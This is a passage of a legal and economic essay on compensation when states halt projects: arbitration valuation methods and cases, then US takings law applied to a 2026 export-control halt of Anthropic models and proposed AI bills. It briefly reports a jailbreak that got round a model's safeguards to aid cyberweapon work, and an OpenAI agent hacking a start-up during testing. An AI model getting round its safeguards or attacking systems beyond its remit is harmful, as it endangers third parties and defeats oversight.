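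A stability clause in the project company's contract with the state would benefit Birch almost as much as Alder, because the company could enforce it regardless of who its shareholders were or what they knew when they bought in.

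## Putting a figure on the loss

The estimate for Alder and Birch covered only the money they had put into the gas store. Real investors would probably also claim the profits the store would have earned over the rest of its licence, and arbitrators sometimes award such profits.

### What full reparation means

Investment treaties usually require a state that lawfully expropriates an investment to pay its market value just before the expropriation became known. Many don't say what a state owes for breaking the treaty. For that, tribunals rely on a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a factory at Chorzów. Under that judgment, a state that has acted unlawfully must undo the effects of its act as fully as it can, leaving the owner where it would probably have been otherwise. ICSID's *Award on Damages* (2024) in *Eco Oro v.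 Colombia* describes this as the standard that investment tribunals routinely apply.

The *Chorzów* rule sets the aim of compensation but does not specify how to calculate it. Tribunals have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the state's breach, and the owner has to prove what would have happened. An owner whose project would have failed anyway has lost little, however badly the state behaved.

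Both sides usually accept market value as the measure of the loss. Tribunals estimate it from sunk costs or discounted future cash flows. Some also use market evidence, such as offers for the project or the prices of similar projects.

### One project under each method

Suppose a company has spent €500 million on a plant that is ready to run. It expects to earn €150 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. The state then bans the plant, and the company can sell the equipment for €100 million.

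Its sunk costs are €400 million, the money spent less the resale value.

A discounted cash flow valuation reduces each year's income to account for time and risk, here by 10% a year. The first year's €150 million is worth about €136 million today and the tenth year's about €58 million. The income from all ten years is worth about €922 million today. That is more than twice the sunk costs because the company expected the plant to be very profitable. Income of about €81 million a year would have earned 10% on the original €500 million.

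Strictly, a tribunal should also subtract the €100 million that the company can still get for its equipment, which leaves €822 million. The company cannot claim its sunk costs as well, because the ten years of income would have repaid them.

If the company still needed one more permit and had a 40% chance of getting it, the €922 million would fall to about €369 million. That is less than the sunk costs, so an owner without its last permit may recover more by claiming what it spent.

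A three-year moratorium costs the company much less than a ban. The same ten years of income, starting three years later, are worth about €692 million, so the loss is about €229 million plus any upkeep in the meantime. This assumes that the plant can still run for its full ten years. If the licence expires on a fixed date, the company loses the first three years of income, and the loss rises to about €373 million. A state that imposes a moratorium can therefore considerably reduce the compensation it may owe by extending the licence for the same period.

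The table shows how these results, in millions of euros, change with the discount rate. The cash-flow figures exclude the resale value.

| Basis of the claim | 5% rate | 10% rate | 15% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Discounted cash flow, permanent ban | 1,158 | 922 | 753 |
| The same with a 40% chance of the last permit | 463 | 369 | 301 |
| Three-year delay | 158 | 229 | 258 |

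States usually want a high discount rate because it makes distant profits worth less. In a dispute over a moratorium, however, a high rate can work against them because it increases the loss from receiving the same income three years late.

The discount rate should also exclude any risk that the valuation counts elsewhere. If an expert multiplies the result by a 40% chance of getting a permit and then raises the discount rate because the permit is uncertain, they have counted the same risk twice.

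Interest also matters because these cases last so long. If the award comes eight years after the ban, compound interest of 5% a year would turn €922 million into about €1.36 billion. Simple interest at the same rate would give about €1.29 billion. The *Eco Oro* investors asked for 6.6% a year, compounded every six months from August 2016, which would have raised their claim from $696 million to about $1.17 billion by the date of the award.

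### When a project has never earned anything

Tribunals readily use discounted cash flow to value a business with a record of profits. Most projects halted in the planning stage have no such record, and tribunals have disagreed about whether to estimate future profits without one.

In *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal said that the discounted cash flow method works when all or a significant part of a list of conditions are met. The business should have a financial record, a detailed plan drawn up before the dispute, predictable selling prices and secure financing. The expert must be able to measure the country's political risk, and regulation must be light or at least predictable. The tribunal refused to use the method for Rusoro's gold mines, partly because the company had no proven record and might not have been able to raise the money it needed. It also warned that small changes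 in the assumptions can produce very different results, so tribunals should check the results against another method.

In ICSID's *Award* (2019), the tribunal in *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* reviewed *Rusoro* and similar cases and reduced the matter to two questions: whether the project would have started operating and made a profit if the state had kept to the treaty, and whether the tribunal can calculate those profits with reasonable confidence. A "fundamental uncertainty" about the first question rules out a valuation based on those profits, but doubts about the second may only mean that the tribunal should make deductions.

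An owner that has never produced anything may still be able to show predictable income if it would sell a commodity with a market price. In *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016), the arbitrators thought they could predict income from a gold mine without a production record, because gold has a market price and the costs of an open pit are well known. They still based the award on share prices and market multiples instead of discounted cash flow. They rejected sunk costs, which measure what an owner spent rather than what a buyer would pay. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015), the tribunal declined to predict income from a mine with proven reserves because nobody knew who would finance it or on what terms. It relied instead on offers that buyers had made for the mine or for the company's shares. Such offers are good evidence because the buyer has already accounted for the risks in the amount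 offered.

### Two mines and two very different awards

Tethyan, a joint venture of two large mining companies, Barrick and Antofagasta, found copper and gold at Reko Diq, in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. It applied for a mining lease in 2011, but the province refused. IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019) gives the original investment as $150 million. The company put its spending at more than $220 million, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019). It reportedly claimed $11.43 billion, according to Allens' *Australian investor wins big at ICSID* (2019).

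The tribunal awarded $4.087 billion in damages, more than 18 times the higher of the two spending figures. It also awarded $1.753 billion in interest, equal to 43% of the damages, and nearly $62 million in costs, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented Tethyan.

Tethyan persuaded the arbitrators with a feasibility study that had taken several years and many outside consultants. Tethyan's owners had run copper and gold mines around the world and were ready to invest much more of their own money. The tribunal accepted that water, security, local opposition and the lack of agreed terms with the authorities were risks, and treated them as reasons to adjust the price. IISD reports deductions for weak security planning, environmental and social costs, and the chance that Pakistan would not renew the licence.

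Pakistan also made a tactical mistake. Its experts criticised many of the figures in Tethyan's valuation but offered few of their own and did not prepare a cash-flow calculation. That left the arbitrators to correct Tethyan's model without another model to compare it to.

Tethyan's expert used a version of the method known as modern DCF, which reduces the expected income for particular risks, such as swings in the copper price, and then discounts the rest at a risk-free rate. The traditional version puts most of the risk into one higher discount rate. *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation* (Palomino and Duquesne, 2020) reports that the traditional approach gave the project a negative value. The two valuations are not directly comparable because they used different inputs, and the tribunal noted that neither side had prepared an up-to-date traditional valuation for the case.

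Pakistan had tried unsuccessfully in 2017 to remove one of the arbitrators, Stanimir Alexandrov, partly because he was acting as counsel in another case where the same unusual method was at issue (*Fear of the unknown* describes the challenge). His undisclosed ties to a valuation firm later led to the annulment of *Eiser v. Spain*, in which he was also an arbitrator.

Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine at Santa Ana in southern Peru. Protests against mining there became violent in 2011, and Peru revoked the company's authorisation. In 2017 the tribunal found that this was an unlawful indirect expropriation. Bear Creek had claimed $522.2 million, including losses on a second project, according to the award in ICSID (2021). Its experts had valued Santa Ana alone at $224.2 million using discounted cash flow.

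The tribunal in Bear Creek v. Peru valued the mine as of 23 June 2011, the day before the public announcement, while Peru argued for 24 June. The choice mattered because Bear Creek's shares fell nearly 25% on the 24th, and an owner's compensation should not be reduced because buyers have heard that the state is about to take the property.

The date made no difference, because all three arbitrators rejected discounted cash flow. The project still lacked many permits and had little prospect of gaining a "social licence", meaning acceptance by the people who live nearby. No similar mine operated in the area, and Peru had suspended new mining applications across the region for three years. The arbitrators doubted that a buyer in June 2011 would have paid a price based on decades of future silver sales.

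The tribunal awarded Bear Creek $18.2 million, which was the $21.8 million it had spent less the $3.6 million it spent before Peru authorised it to own the mining rights, according to IISD's *Canadian mining company awarded sunk costs only in compensation for Peruvian expropriation* (2017). Philippe Sands, who dissented on the amount, would have halved the award because he thought the company had helped to cause the unrest. Mining Weekly's *Bear Creek wins C$30.4m award in international arbitration against Peru* (2017) puts the total, with interest and costs, at C$30.4 million.

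Neither company had every permission it needed to mine, so the missing permits cannot explain the whole difference between $4 billion and $18 million. Tethyan had better evidence that its mine would have been built. But under the two-question test, an investor may receive decades of profits if its project is judged slightly more likely than not to succeed, and only its money back if the project is judged slightly less likely. Multiplying the profits by the chance of success, as in the third row of the table above, would bring the awards for two such projects closer together.

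### How a permit deadline raised Rockhopper's award

Rockhopper bought its Italian business for about €36 million in 2014. Its claim over the Ombrina Mare field, for money spent and expected profits, was worth perhaps $200 million to $300 million, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. The first tribunal valued the loss using discounted cash flow as of 29 January 2016, the day Italy refused the concession, and awarded €184 million before tax. It added €6.7 million for decommissioning, with interest at four percentage points above the euro interbank rate, compounded yearly.

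The field had never produced commercially, but the award was high because the arbitrators had found that the missed 15-day deadline entitled Rockhopper to the concession. The tribunal therefore had no need to discount for the chance of a refusal. In the worked project, the same finding would raise the loss from €369 million to €922 million. The price Rockhopper had paid was about a fifth of the award, which suggests that investors in 2014 thought a concession far from certain.

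The disputed deadline therefore matters as much to the amount as it did to liability. If the new tribunal decides that Rockhopper had only a good chance of a concession, it could still rule for the company but award much less. This makes the annulled figure a poor starting point for estimating compensation for other drilling bans.

### Why Eco Oro won and received nothing

Eco Oro won on liability in 2021 because Colombia had sent contradictory signals about mining in the Santurbán páramo. It claimed $696 million, based on the prices paid for three neighbouring mining properties, a method that industry guidelines endorse for projects at this stage. On 15 July 2024 the tribunal awarded it no damages.

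The majority reasoned that the project had lost its value because Colombia drew a boundary around the páramo in 2014 and then, in August 2016, removed more than half of the concession area. The tribunal had already held that both acts were lawful uses of Colombia's police powers. Colombia breached the treaty through the confusion surrounding those acts, including its failure to draw a final boundary. The majority concluded that the only identifiable loss this confusion caused Eco Oro was the opportunity to apply for an environmental licence in the area that remained.

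The arbitrators had asked both sides to value that lost opportunity. Eco Oro declined, saying such a valuation would be inappropriate. It argued that buyers of the neighbouring properties had already allowed for the risk of being refused a licence, so a further discount would count that risk twice. This argument is right in principle, but Colombia pointed out that the company's mining experts had assumed Angostura would get a licence, and its valuation experts had not compared Angostura's licensing risk with that of the other three properties.

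The tribunal tried to estimate the odds of a licence itself, but the majority wrote that it could not do so "without a crystal ball". The government's scientists had included a strip of land between the páramo and the forest below within the boundary, which increased the overlap with the gold deposit from 6% to 60%. The environment ministry thought an error of 150 metres in altitude was possible in places, and this could have moved the boundary by up to 250 metres.

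Eco Oro called the award "deeply flawed" and said it contradicted the earlier finding of a breach. The commentary *Eco Oro v Colombia* defends the award, arguing that the company never proved that the breach caused it a loss. Latham & Watkins, which represented Colombia, also stresses in *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024) that the company failed to prove it would have obtained a licence. Horacio Grigera Naón dissented (*2nd Note of Dissent*).

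The result is harsh in one respect, because the tribunal accepted that Colombia might be benefiting from its own failure to settle the boundary, which had made the odds unknowable. IISD reports that Colombia's Constitutional Court had also struck down the 2014 boundary in 2017 for lack of public consultation. Even so, a claimant that refuses a request for a figure can hardly expect the arbitrators to supply one. Eco Oro's legal, expert and financing costs had reached $32.4 million. An owner in its position should submit a fallback valuation, even a rough one, in case the tribunal rejects the main claim.

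### Should a state pay for profits that nobody earned?

Supporters of cash-flow awards rely on *Chorzów*. They argue that an owner repaid only what it spent loses the profit it invested to earn, while the state in effect buys a successful project at cost. Exploration companies would lose most. Suppose a company drills five wells at €25 million each, and only the last finds oil, in a field worth €200 million. If the state halts the project and repays only the cost of that well, the company loses €100 million on a sensible venture. Companies that expect such treatment will explore less or demand better terms.

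Compensation based on sunk costs can also overpay an owner. If the €500 million plant would earn only €30 million a year, its cash flow would be worth about €184 million, and repaying €400 million in sunk costs would reward a bad investment. States know this, and Peru told the *Bear Creek* tribunal that Venezuela had probably accepted discounted cash flow in another mining case because its own expert's model gave a negative value.

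Critics reply that cash-flow awards often give investors a windfall. The owner receives decades of projected profit without building the mine, finding customers or living through a price crash. The discount rate is supposed to account for all of this, but in practice the owner's experts choose optimistic assumptions, and the arbitrators have to find the errors. Boué, writing about the Vattenfall settlement, says that claims in these arbitrations are "usually wildly inflated".

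The prospect of such awards may also discourage governments from regulating, an effect often called regulatory chill. There is some evidence of this in Italy, which exempted pending applications from its 2012 drilling ban partly to avoid lawsuits. But a government that pays nothing for the losses it causes has too little reason to weigh them against the benefits of a halt. Regulatory chill is a stronger objection when the possible award is out of proportion to what the owner put at risk.

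The purpose of the state's act should matter more than it usually does. A government that takes over a mine can pay compensation out of the mine's income, but one that halts a project for safety gets no income from it and must pay the whole award from its budget. The *Tethyan* tribunal found evidence that Pakistan planned its own mine at the site, so a full market-value award is easier to defend there, and the case is a weak guide to compensation for a safety ban. When a safety ban stops a project that has never operated, sunk costs plus a reasonable return would be a fairer measure. For a plant with years of accounts, discounted cash flow probably gives the best estimate available.

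### From one project to a whole industry

A government planning to halt an entire industry might add up the cash-flow value of every project in it. That total is an upper limit on compensation, and the expected bill can be much lower. Ten plants like the one in the example would have a combined value of about €9.2 billion. Suppose that six have foreign owners who can bring a claim under a treaty, that each has a 30% chance of winning, and that winners are equally likely to be awarded the plant's discounted cash-flow value or its sunk costs. The expected bill is then about €1.2 billion.

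That average can also mislead, because the six claims would probably depend on the same treaty wording and the same evidence of danger, so they might all succeed or all fail. If all six succeeded, the state would owe about €4 billion. A finance ministry should plan for both the average and a €4 billion loss.

### What owners claimed and what states paid

The table covers the main disputes over halted projects and leaves out interest and legal costs where possible. Many of the owners that received nothing lost on jurisdiction or liability before any court or tribunal assessed their loss, so the table doesn't show how accurate their valuations were. The lease refund is unusual because a court can order the return of a purchase price without relying on a forecast. The German settlements are the only large payments, and both sides were negotiating over a known quantity of electricity.

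| Owner and halt | Claimed | Awarded or agreed | Paid by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall, German nuclear exit (treaty claim) | €4.7 billion | €1.43 billion in a settlement | €1.43 billion |
| All four German nuclear utilities, including Vattenfall | roughly €19 billion | €2.43 billion in a settlement | €2.43 billion |
| RWE, Dutch coal ban | €1.4 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Uniper, Dutch coal ban | about €1 billion | nothing | nothing |
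| TC Energy, Keystone XL | about $15 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Rockhopper, Italian drilling ban | perhaps $200 million to $300 million | €190.7 million, annulled | nothing so far |
| Eco Oro, Colombian páramo | $696 million | nothing | nothing |
| Lone Pine, St. Lawrence drilling ban | $103.6 million | nothing | nothing |
| Allied-General, US reprocessing plant | $500 million | nothing | nothing |
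| Mobil and Marathon, North Carolina leases | $156 million | $156 million | $156 million |

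## A halt to frontier AI under US law

The United States has halted frontier AI once, for 18 days in June 2026, and nobody appears to have asked for compensation. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two newest models from Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. A longer or broader halt would raise the takings questions that American courts have worked through for land, mines and power plants. Those questions are awkward to apply to AI developers, because much of what they own is secret information and they never needed a licence to create it.

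### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. It is a restricted version of Mythos 5, which the company had offered to only a few customers because it feared misuse in cyberattacks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine developers' most advanced models for up to a month before release.

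Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

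Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed on sale, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### Whether using a model is an export

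Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can impose this requirement immediately, without consulting the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the letter to all foreign nationals. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

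The larger doubt is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export at all. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

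Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability without its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is a real concern, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of using it. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the export rules exclude a program's compiled code from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

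Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer explaining how to develop a controlled cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That theory would justify filtering dangerous answers more easily than blocking all use by foreigners. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

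These doubts would help a plaintiff asking a court to cancel the order. They would not necessarily defeat a claim for money, because *Darby*, the eviction moratorium case, held that an unlawful order can still count as the government's act if officials issued it within the normal scope of their duties.

### How the order ended without a claim for money

In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release and to work with Amazon,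 Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic could hardly claim the cost of these commitments as a taking, since it agreed to them.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had meanwhile sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

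Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, but reports of the suit mention no demand for compensation. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on them. A federal court normally dismisses a case as moot once the challenged order is gone, unless the plaintiff can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again.

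Legion's claim for compensation would have been weak anyway. Its contract may have been property, but Commerce had directed the order at Anthropic, so Legion was in much the same position as Huntleigh, the airport security company.

Anthropic's loss was more direct, but the company is not known to have sued. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and later thanked the administration for working to resolve it. According to Bove, Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to sue, because it relied on federal contracts, was preparing to go public, and had just learned that the government could switch off its products. The lack of a claim is therefore weak evidence about whether one would have succeeded.

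### What a developer owns

A developer suing over a longer halt would first have to identify its property. The table applies to a halt in which the government stops the training of new models but lets companies keep selling existing ones.

| Asset | Likely status | Use that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of finished models | property, as trade secrets | selling access |
| Weights of a half-trained model | property, as trade secrets | little until training resumes |
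| Training data and methods | property, if kept secret | little until training resumes |
| Chips and data centres | property | running existing models, renting out capacity, resale |
| Customer contracts | property | most continue |
| Profits from models not yet built | not property by themselves | none |

Trade secrets matter so much here because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI models poorly. Copyright requires a human author, but Musser explains that a model's weights come from a mathematical process. Patents cover some specific inventions, but most progress comes from better data, more computing power and know-how.

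In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Pesticide makers had to submit confidential data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register their products, and the agency could use that data to approve competitors' products. The Court held that this use required compensation if the company had submitted its data while a statute promised secrecy. Without such a promise, a company that submits data to sell a regulated product has a much weaker claim.

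*Monsanto* suggests that an AI developer's weights are property, but the developer still has to show that a training halt took them. The dispute in *Monsanto* was over the government using and disclosing secrets, which made them useless for keeping competitors out. Under a halt, the developer keeps its weights and methods secret and loses only the chance to use them, much as the gold-mine owners in *Central Eureka* kept their gold.

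A developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials demanded a copy of the weights and used them without its agreement. The Next Web reports that the administration had earlier opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National Security Agency continued to use it. An agency that uses a model under a contract has not taken property, but a government that banned a model for everyone else and used it without paying would come close to what the government did in *Pewee Coal*, where it seized a coal mine and had to pay compensation.

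Chips and data centres are the easiest assets to claim as property, but their loss is the hardest to show because a company barred from training new models can use the same chips to serve its old ones. The company might have more chips than it needs for that and still owe money under contracts for more chips and electricity. Takings law compensates for the property taken but generally not for such knock-on costs.

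### How xAI pleaded a taking

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now called SpaceXAI, has made the most developed takings argument of any AI company. It sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data covering 12 topics, such as the sources and size of their datasets.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) presents the takings claim in two ways. The company argued that a secret is worth having only because its owner can exclude others, so that forcing disclosure seizes the property outright, as in *Cedar Point*. In case the court disagreed, it also relied on *Penn Central*. It had begun investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and the law reached back to models released since January 2022. Competitors could use the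 disclosures to find the data they lacked. A footnote reserved the company's right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central* altogether.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found the company's pleading too "generalized" and "abstract", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI could not describe a secret in detail in a public complaint without revealing some of it, but courts can seal documents, and a claimant has to identify the property it wants protected.

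The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the disclosure duty remained in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law takes its property.

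The same court had rejected a takings claim in 2025 over an Oregon law that lets the state publish drug companies' trade secrets when it finds this to be in the public interest. The drugmakers' trade association has asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the association complains that the Ninth Circuit denied companies in a highly regulated industry any right to expect confidentiality. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views, and xAI has filed a brief supporting the drugmakers. The Court usually takes such cases after asking, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026), written for a group that opposes the Oregon law.

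A Supreme Court ruling for the drugmakers on the takings question would strengthen AI companies' claims against disclosure rules. It would be much less help to a developer that had to stop training but did not have to disclose its secrets. That developer would have to rely on the *Penn Central* half of xAI's argument, and property owners seldom win under that test.

### No licence to revoke

Nuclear operators and pipeline companies held permits, and a court could tell from the terms roughly what the state had promised. Frontier developers in the United States have trained their models without any federal operating licence, a fact that both the developers and the government could use in a compensation dispute.

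An AI developer could argue that its work needed no permission. Allied-General lost its claim over the Barnwell reprocessing plant partly because it had built the plant under a law that required a further licence, and took the risk that regulators would refuse it. A company that trained a model in 2025 faced no such review. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about highly regulated industries would not fit that company well either.

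The government would reply that a lack of regulation is not a promise to leave an industry alone. Without a licence, the developer has no fixed term, no list of grounds for revocation and no official assurance to rely on. Its freedom to do what the law does not yet forbid is a weak basis for a property claim, as the rifle importer found in *Mitchell Arms*.

The government could also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote days before the June order that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks. A developer that has called for such a power cannot easily claim surprise when Congress grants it. But Amodei attached conditions, including outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. His essay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic expected a halt under a proper statute than that it expected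 the letter it received.

The government probably has the stronger argument here for money spent after June 2026, when every developer could see that a halt was possible. It is less clear which side has the stronger argument for money spent several years earlier.

### Eighteen days, a year, or for good

Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, courts compare the length of a temporary halt with the property's whole life. AI models have short commercial lives because better ones soon replace them. The table uses invented lifetimes to show what share of an asset's remaining life would be lost if the owner could not use it at all during a halt.

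| Asset and remaining life | 18-day halt | One-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 1 year | 5% | 100% |
| Chips, 5 years | 1% | 20% |
| Data centre, 20 years | 0.2% | 5% |

If Anthropic had sued over the June order, its most promising argument would have been about how the government acted. Commerce singled out one company, gave it no detailed written reasons, and reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

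But the claim would very probably have failed. The economic loss was small compared with losses that owners have had to bear without compensation, and Anthropic could sell its other models throughout. The government could also call the order an emergency measure, which is more convincing for 18 days than for a year. It might add that it had restricted only foreign users and that Anthropic chose to cut off American users, though Anthropic could fairly answer that it had no other way to comply.

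A one-year moratorium on training, applied to every developer, would cost far more but be easier for the government to defend as fair, because it would not single anyone out. Companies could still sell existing models, which might earn more than expected because no new American model would replace them that year. A court could deduct that gain from the loss.

Developers would say that the reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* does not hold for AI because a half-trained model, unlike land around a lake, may be obsolete by the time a moratorium ends. Legion argued similarly in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". This argument is strongest if foreign developers keep training, because a model becomes obsolete mainly when competitors build better ones. A developer's best chance would be to claim compensation for one nearly finished model, though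 the government would ask the court to look at the company's whole business.

If the moratorium also banned the sale of existing models, the table's figure of 100% would apply to a model with a year left. For that model, a nominally temporary ban would be permanent in effect, which is the possibility Chief Justice Rehnquist warned about in his *Tahoe-Sierra* dissent.

If the government permanently banned both training and sale, developers could argue that they had suffered a total loss under *Lucas*, because weights that nobody may run or sell are close to worthless. But courts have not settled whether *Lucas* covers intangible property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a case about disclosing cigarette ingredients, one of the two judges in the majority applied the total-loss rule to trade secrets and the other thought it should cover only land, as Musser explains.

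The government would rely on the public-danger defence that succeeded in the Barnwell case, but it would need evidence of the danger. The defence would be persuasive for a model that had helped someone attack a power grid, and much less so for all frontier models if most had caused no serious harm. Congress could reduce the risk of owing compensation by letting companies keep selling their existing models, as it let owners keep their machine guns in 1986, but not if the existing models were the danger.

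### What the bills in Congress would change

None of the main bills to limit or ban frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Owners could sue even if a bill had no compensation clause, because a takings claim rests on the Constitution. The bills would mainly affect compensation by changing what developers can expect and how much use of their property they keep.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Anyone who started training after the act passed would be in Allied-General's position, spending money on something that regulators might refuse to license. That risk would considerably weaken any later claim for compensation. Developers could also challenge the regulators' decision before suing for money, and a court might dismiss a suit as premature if the developer had not sought a decision first.

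The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give companies time to adjust but make it harder for the government to defend them as emergency measures. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers might compare them to the union organisers in *Cedar Point*, but the Supreme Court said there that ordinary safety inspections are generally not takings.

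The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems. The ban on superintelligence would take little from anyone, because nobody has built such a system. The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, and the size of any compensation claim would depend largely on whether models already on sale have those traits.

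In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The emergency defence is best suited to acts such as shutting down a particular model while it is causing damage. The defence would weaken if officials kept the model offline long after the damage had stopped.

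Congress could also write a compensation procedure into any of these bills. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* required companies to arbitrate disputes over the value of data before going to court, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Musser recommends something similar for AI disclosure rules, partly because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Such a procedure would also give the government an earlier idea of what it might owe for a halt.

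### Why a voluntary pause is a weaker claim

Before the June order, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the company had agreed, it would have lost about the same revenue but would have had no order to challenge. A takings claim requires the government to have taken something, and a company that stops selling a product at an official's request has, at least formally, acted voluntarily.

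Judging by earlier cases, an AI company that stopped because the government urged it to would probably have no claim to compensation. The landowners in *Taylor* lost even though the Air Force's warning had led the wind-farm developer to leave, and official encouragement to build gave Barnwell's owners no claim.

A developer could argue that the request was effectively an order, especially if officials had threatened export controls. That argument is reasonable, but the developer would have to prove what officials said, often in private calls, and what would have happened if it had refused. The argument would be stronger if the government had a clear legal power to carry out the threat and had said in writing that it would do so.

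Companies may still prefer to agree to a voluntary pause, because it avoids a public fight and they can end it when they choose. But a developer that wants to keep its claim to compensation should ask for a written order before it stops, or for a contract that sets a payment and a date when sales can resume.

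## Foreign investors' claims over an AI halt, with a worked estimate

A US developer cannot bring a claim against the United States under an investment treaty, but a foreign shareholder, a bank abroad that lent to it or a foreign owner of its data centre might be able to. The developer might also have a claim against another country that halted its business there.

No tribunal is known to have ruled on a halt to an AI model. In their study for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 treaty disputes involving technology companies, most still pending. They expect many more, but two of the three are lawyers at the firm Cooley, and law firms earn fees from such disputes.

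### Which investors have a treaty

The free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea lets investors from either country bring claims against the other country's government. US investors in the online retailer Coupang have given notice of such claims, according to *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a note by the law firm White & Case. The investors say that Korea treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than comparable Korean and Chinese companies. The agreement ties fair treatment to the customary minimum standard, and Lone Pine failed to prove a breach of that standard in its case over drilling under the St. Lawrence. A Korean shareholder in a US AI developer would face the same strict test.

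A Canadian pension fund with shares in that developer could not bring a claim, because the USMCA does not let Canadian investors take the United States to arbitration.

American companies have the same problem in some of the countries where they are building most. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, which the law firm labels as advertising, mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates and Google's $15 billion AI hub in India. The United States has no investment treaty in force with either country. To bring a treaty claim, each company would need to hold its investment through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, and to have set up that structure before the dispute was foreseeable.

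| Investor | State ordering the halt | Can the investor bring a treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean | United States | yes, but only under the minimum standard |
| US | South Korea | yes, but only under the minimum standard |
| Canadian | United States | no |
| US | India or the United Arab Emirates | only through a subsidiary in a third country |

### What counts as an AI investment, and where it is

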